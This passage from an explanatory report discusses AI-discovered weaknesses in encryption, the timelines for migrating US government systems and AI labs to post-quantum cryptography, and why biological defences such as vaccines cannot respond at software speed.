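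The main defence, the *post-quantum* standards, already exists. Cryptographers developed these standards to resist future quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics that doesn't share the newly found weaknesses. Governments were preparing for the switch before the announcement. On 1 October, NSA (2026) had set out measures for US national security systems. Organisations still have to install the new cryptography, which they had planned to do over many years.

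OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to finish by the middle of 2027. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that an executive order requires critical US federal systems to switch by the end of 2030. The deadline for all national security systems is 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. The table shows how long each group would be exposed if a practical attack became affordable on different dates. It treats "by 2035" as the start of that year.

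| System | Attack from start of 2028 | From start of 2030 | From start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | none | none | none |
| Critical US federal systems | 3 years | 1 year | none |
| All US national security systems | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Migrating a year earlier removes up to a year of exposure, however fast AI is improving. The date of a practical attack is uncertain. The US government agrees with OpenAI and Anthropic that there is no immediate and widespread threat. The companies also point out that other laboratories exist, so withholding the methods delays rediscovery but doesn't prevent it. The open-weight lag is a poor guide to the length of that delay, because AISI measured the lag on hacking tasks with released models, while this discovery came from mathematical research with unreleased ones.

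The dates on the defenders' side are uncertain too. Deadlines slip, and the replacement could have weaknesses of its own. Anthropic has published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind most of the new standards. Shortly before the NSA's warning of 2 December, the company also announced that its models had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. Arab News reported that this method cannot currently support practical attacks. If a later method could, organisations that had just migrated would have to do so again.

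### Defences that cannot move at the speed of software

These windows don't apply to biology. PHP's maintainers released a fix one day after announcing the problem, and every website could download it at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested in people, manufactured and delivered. Regulators authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials will still take time because people's bodies have to respond.

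Attackers would also be slower with biology. A hacker can test an attack on a copy of the target thousands of times in a night, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and each experiment takes days or weeks. The four days between publication and attack in the BeyondTrust case and the one-day PHP repair are therefore poor guides to the speed of biological attack and defence.

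Cybersecurity also produces far more data. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, enough for defenders to notice when attackers speed up. Engineered pandemics have no such record, so nobody can measure how exposure to them is changing, and defenders could not learn from many small failures before a large one. If AI made a software attack and a biological attack possible on the same day, the software defence might be ready within days, while the biological defence might take most of a year even at the pace of the fastest vaccine development so far.
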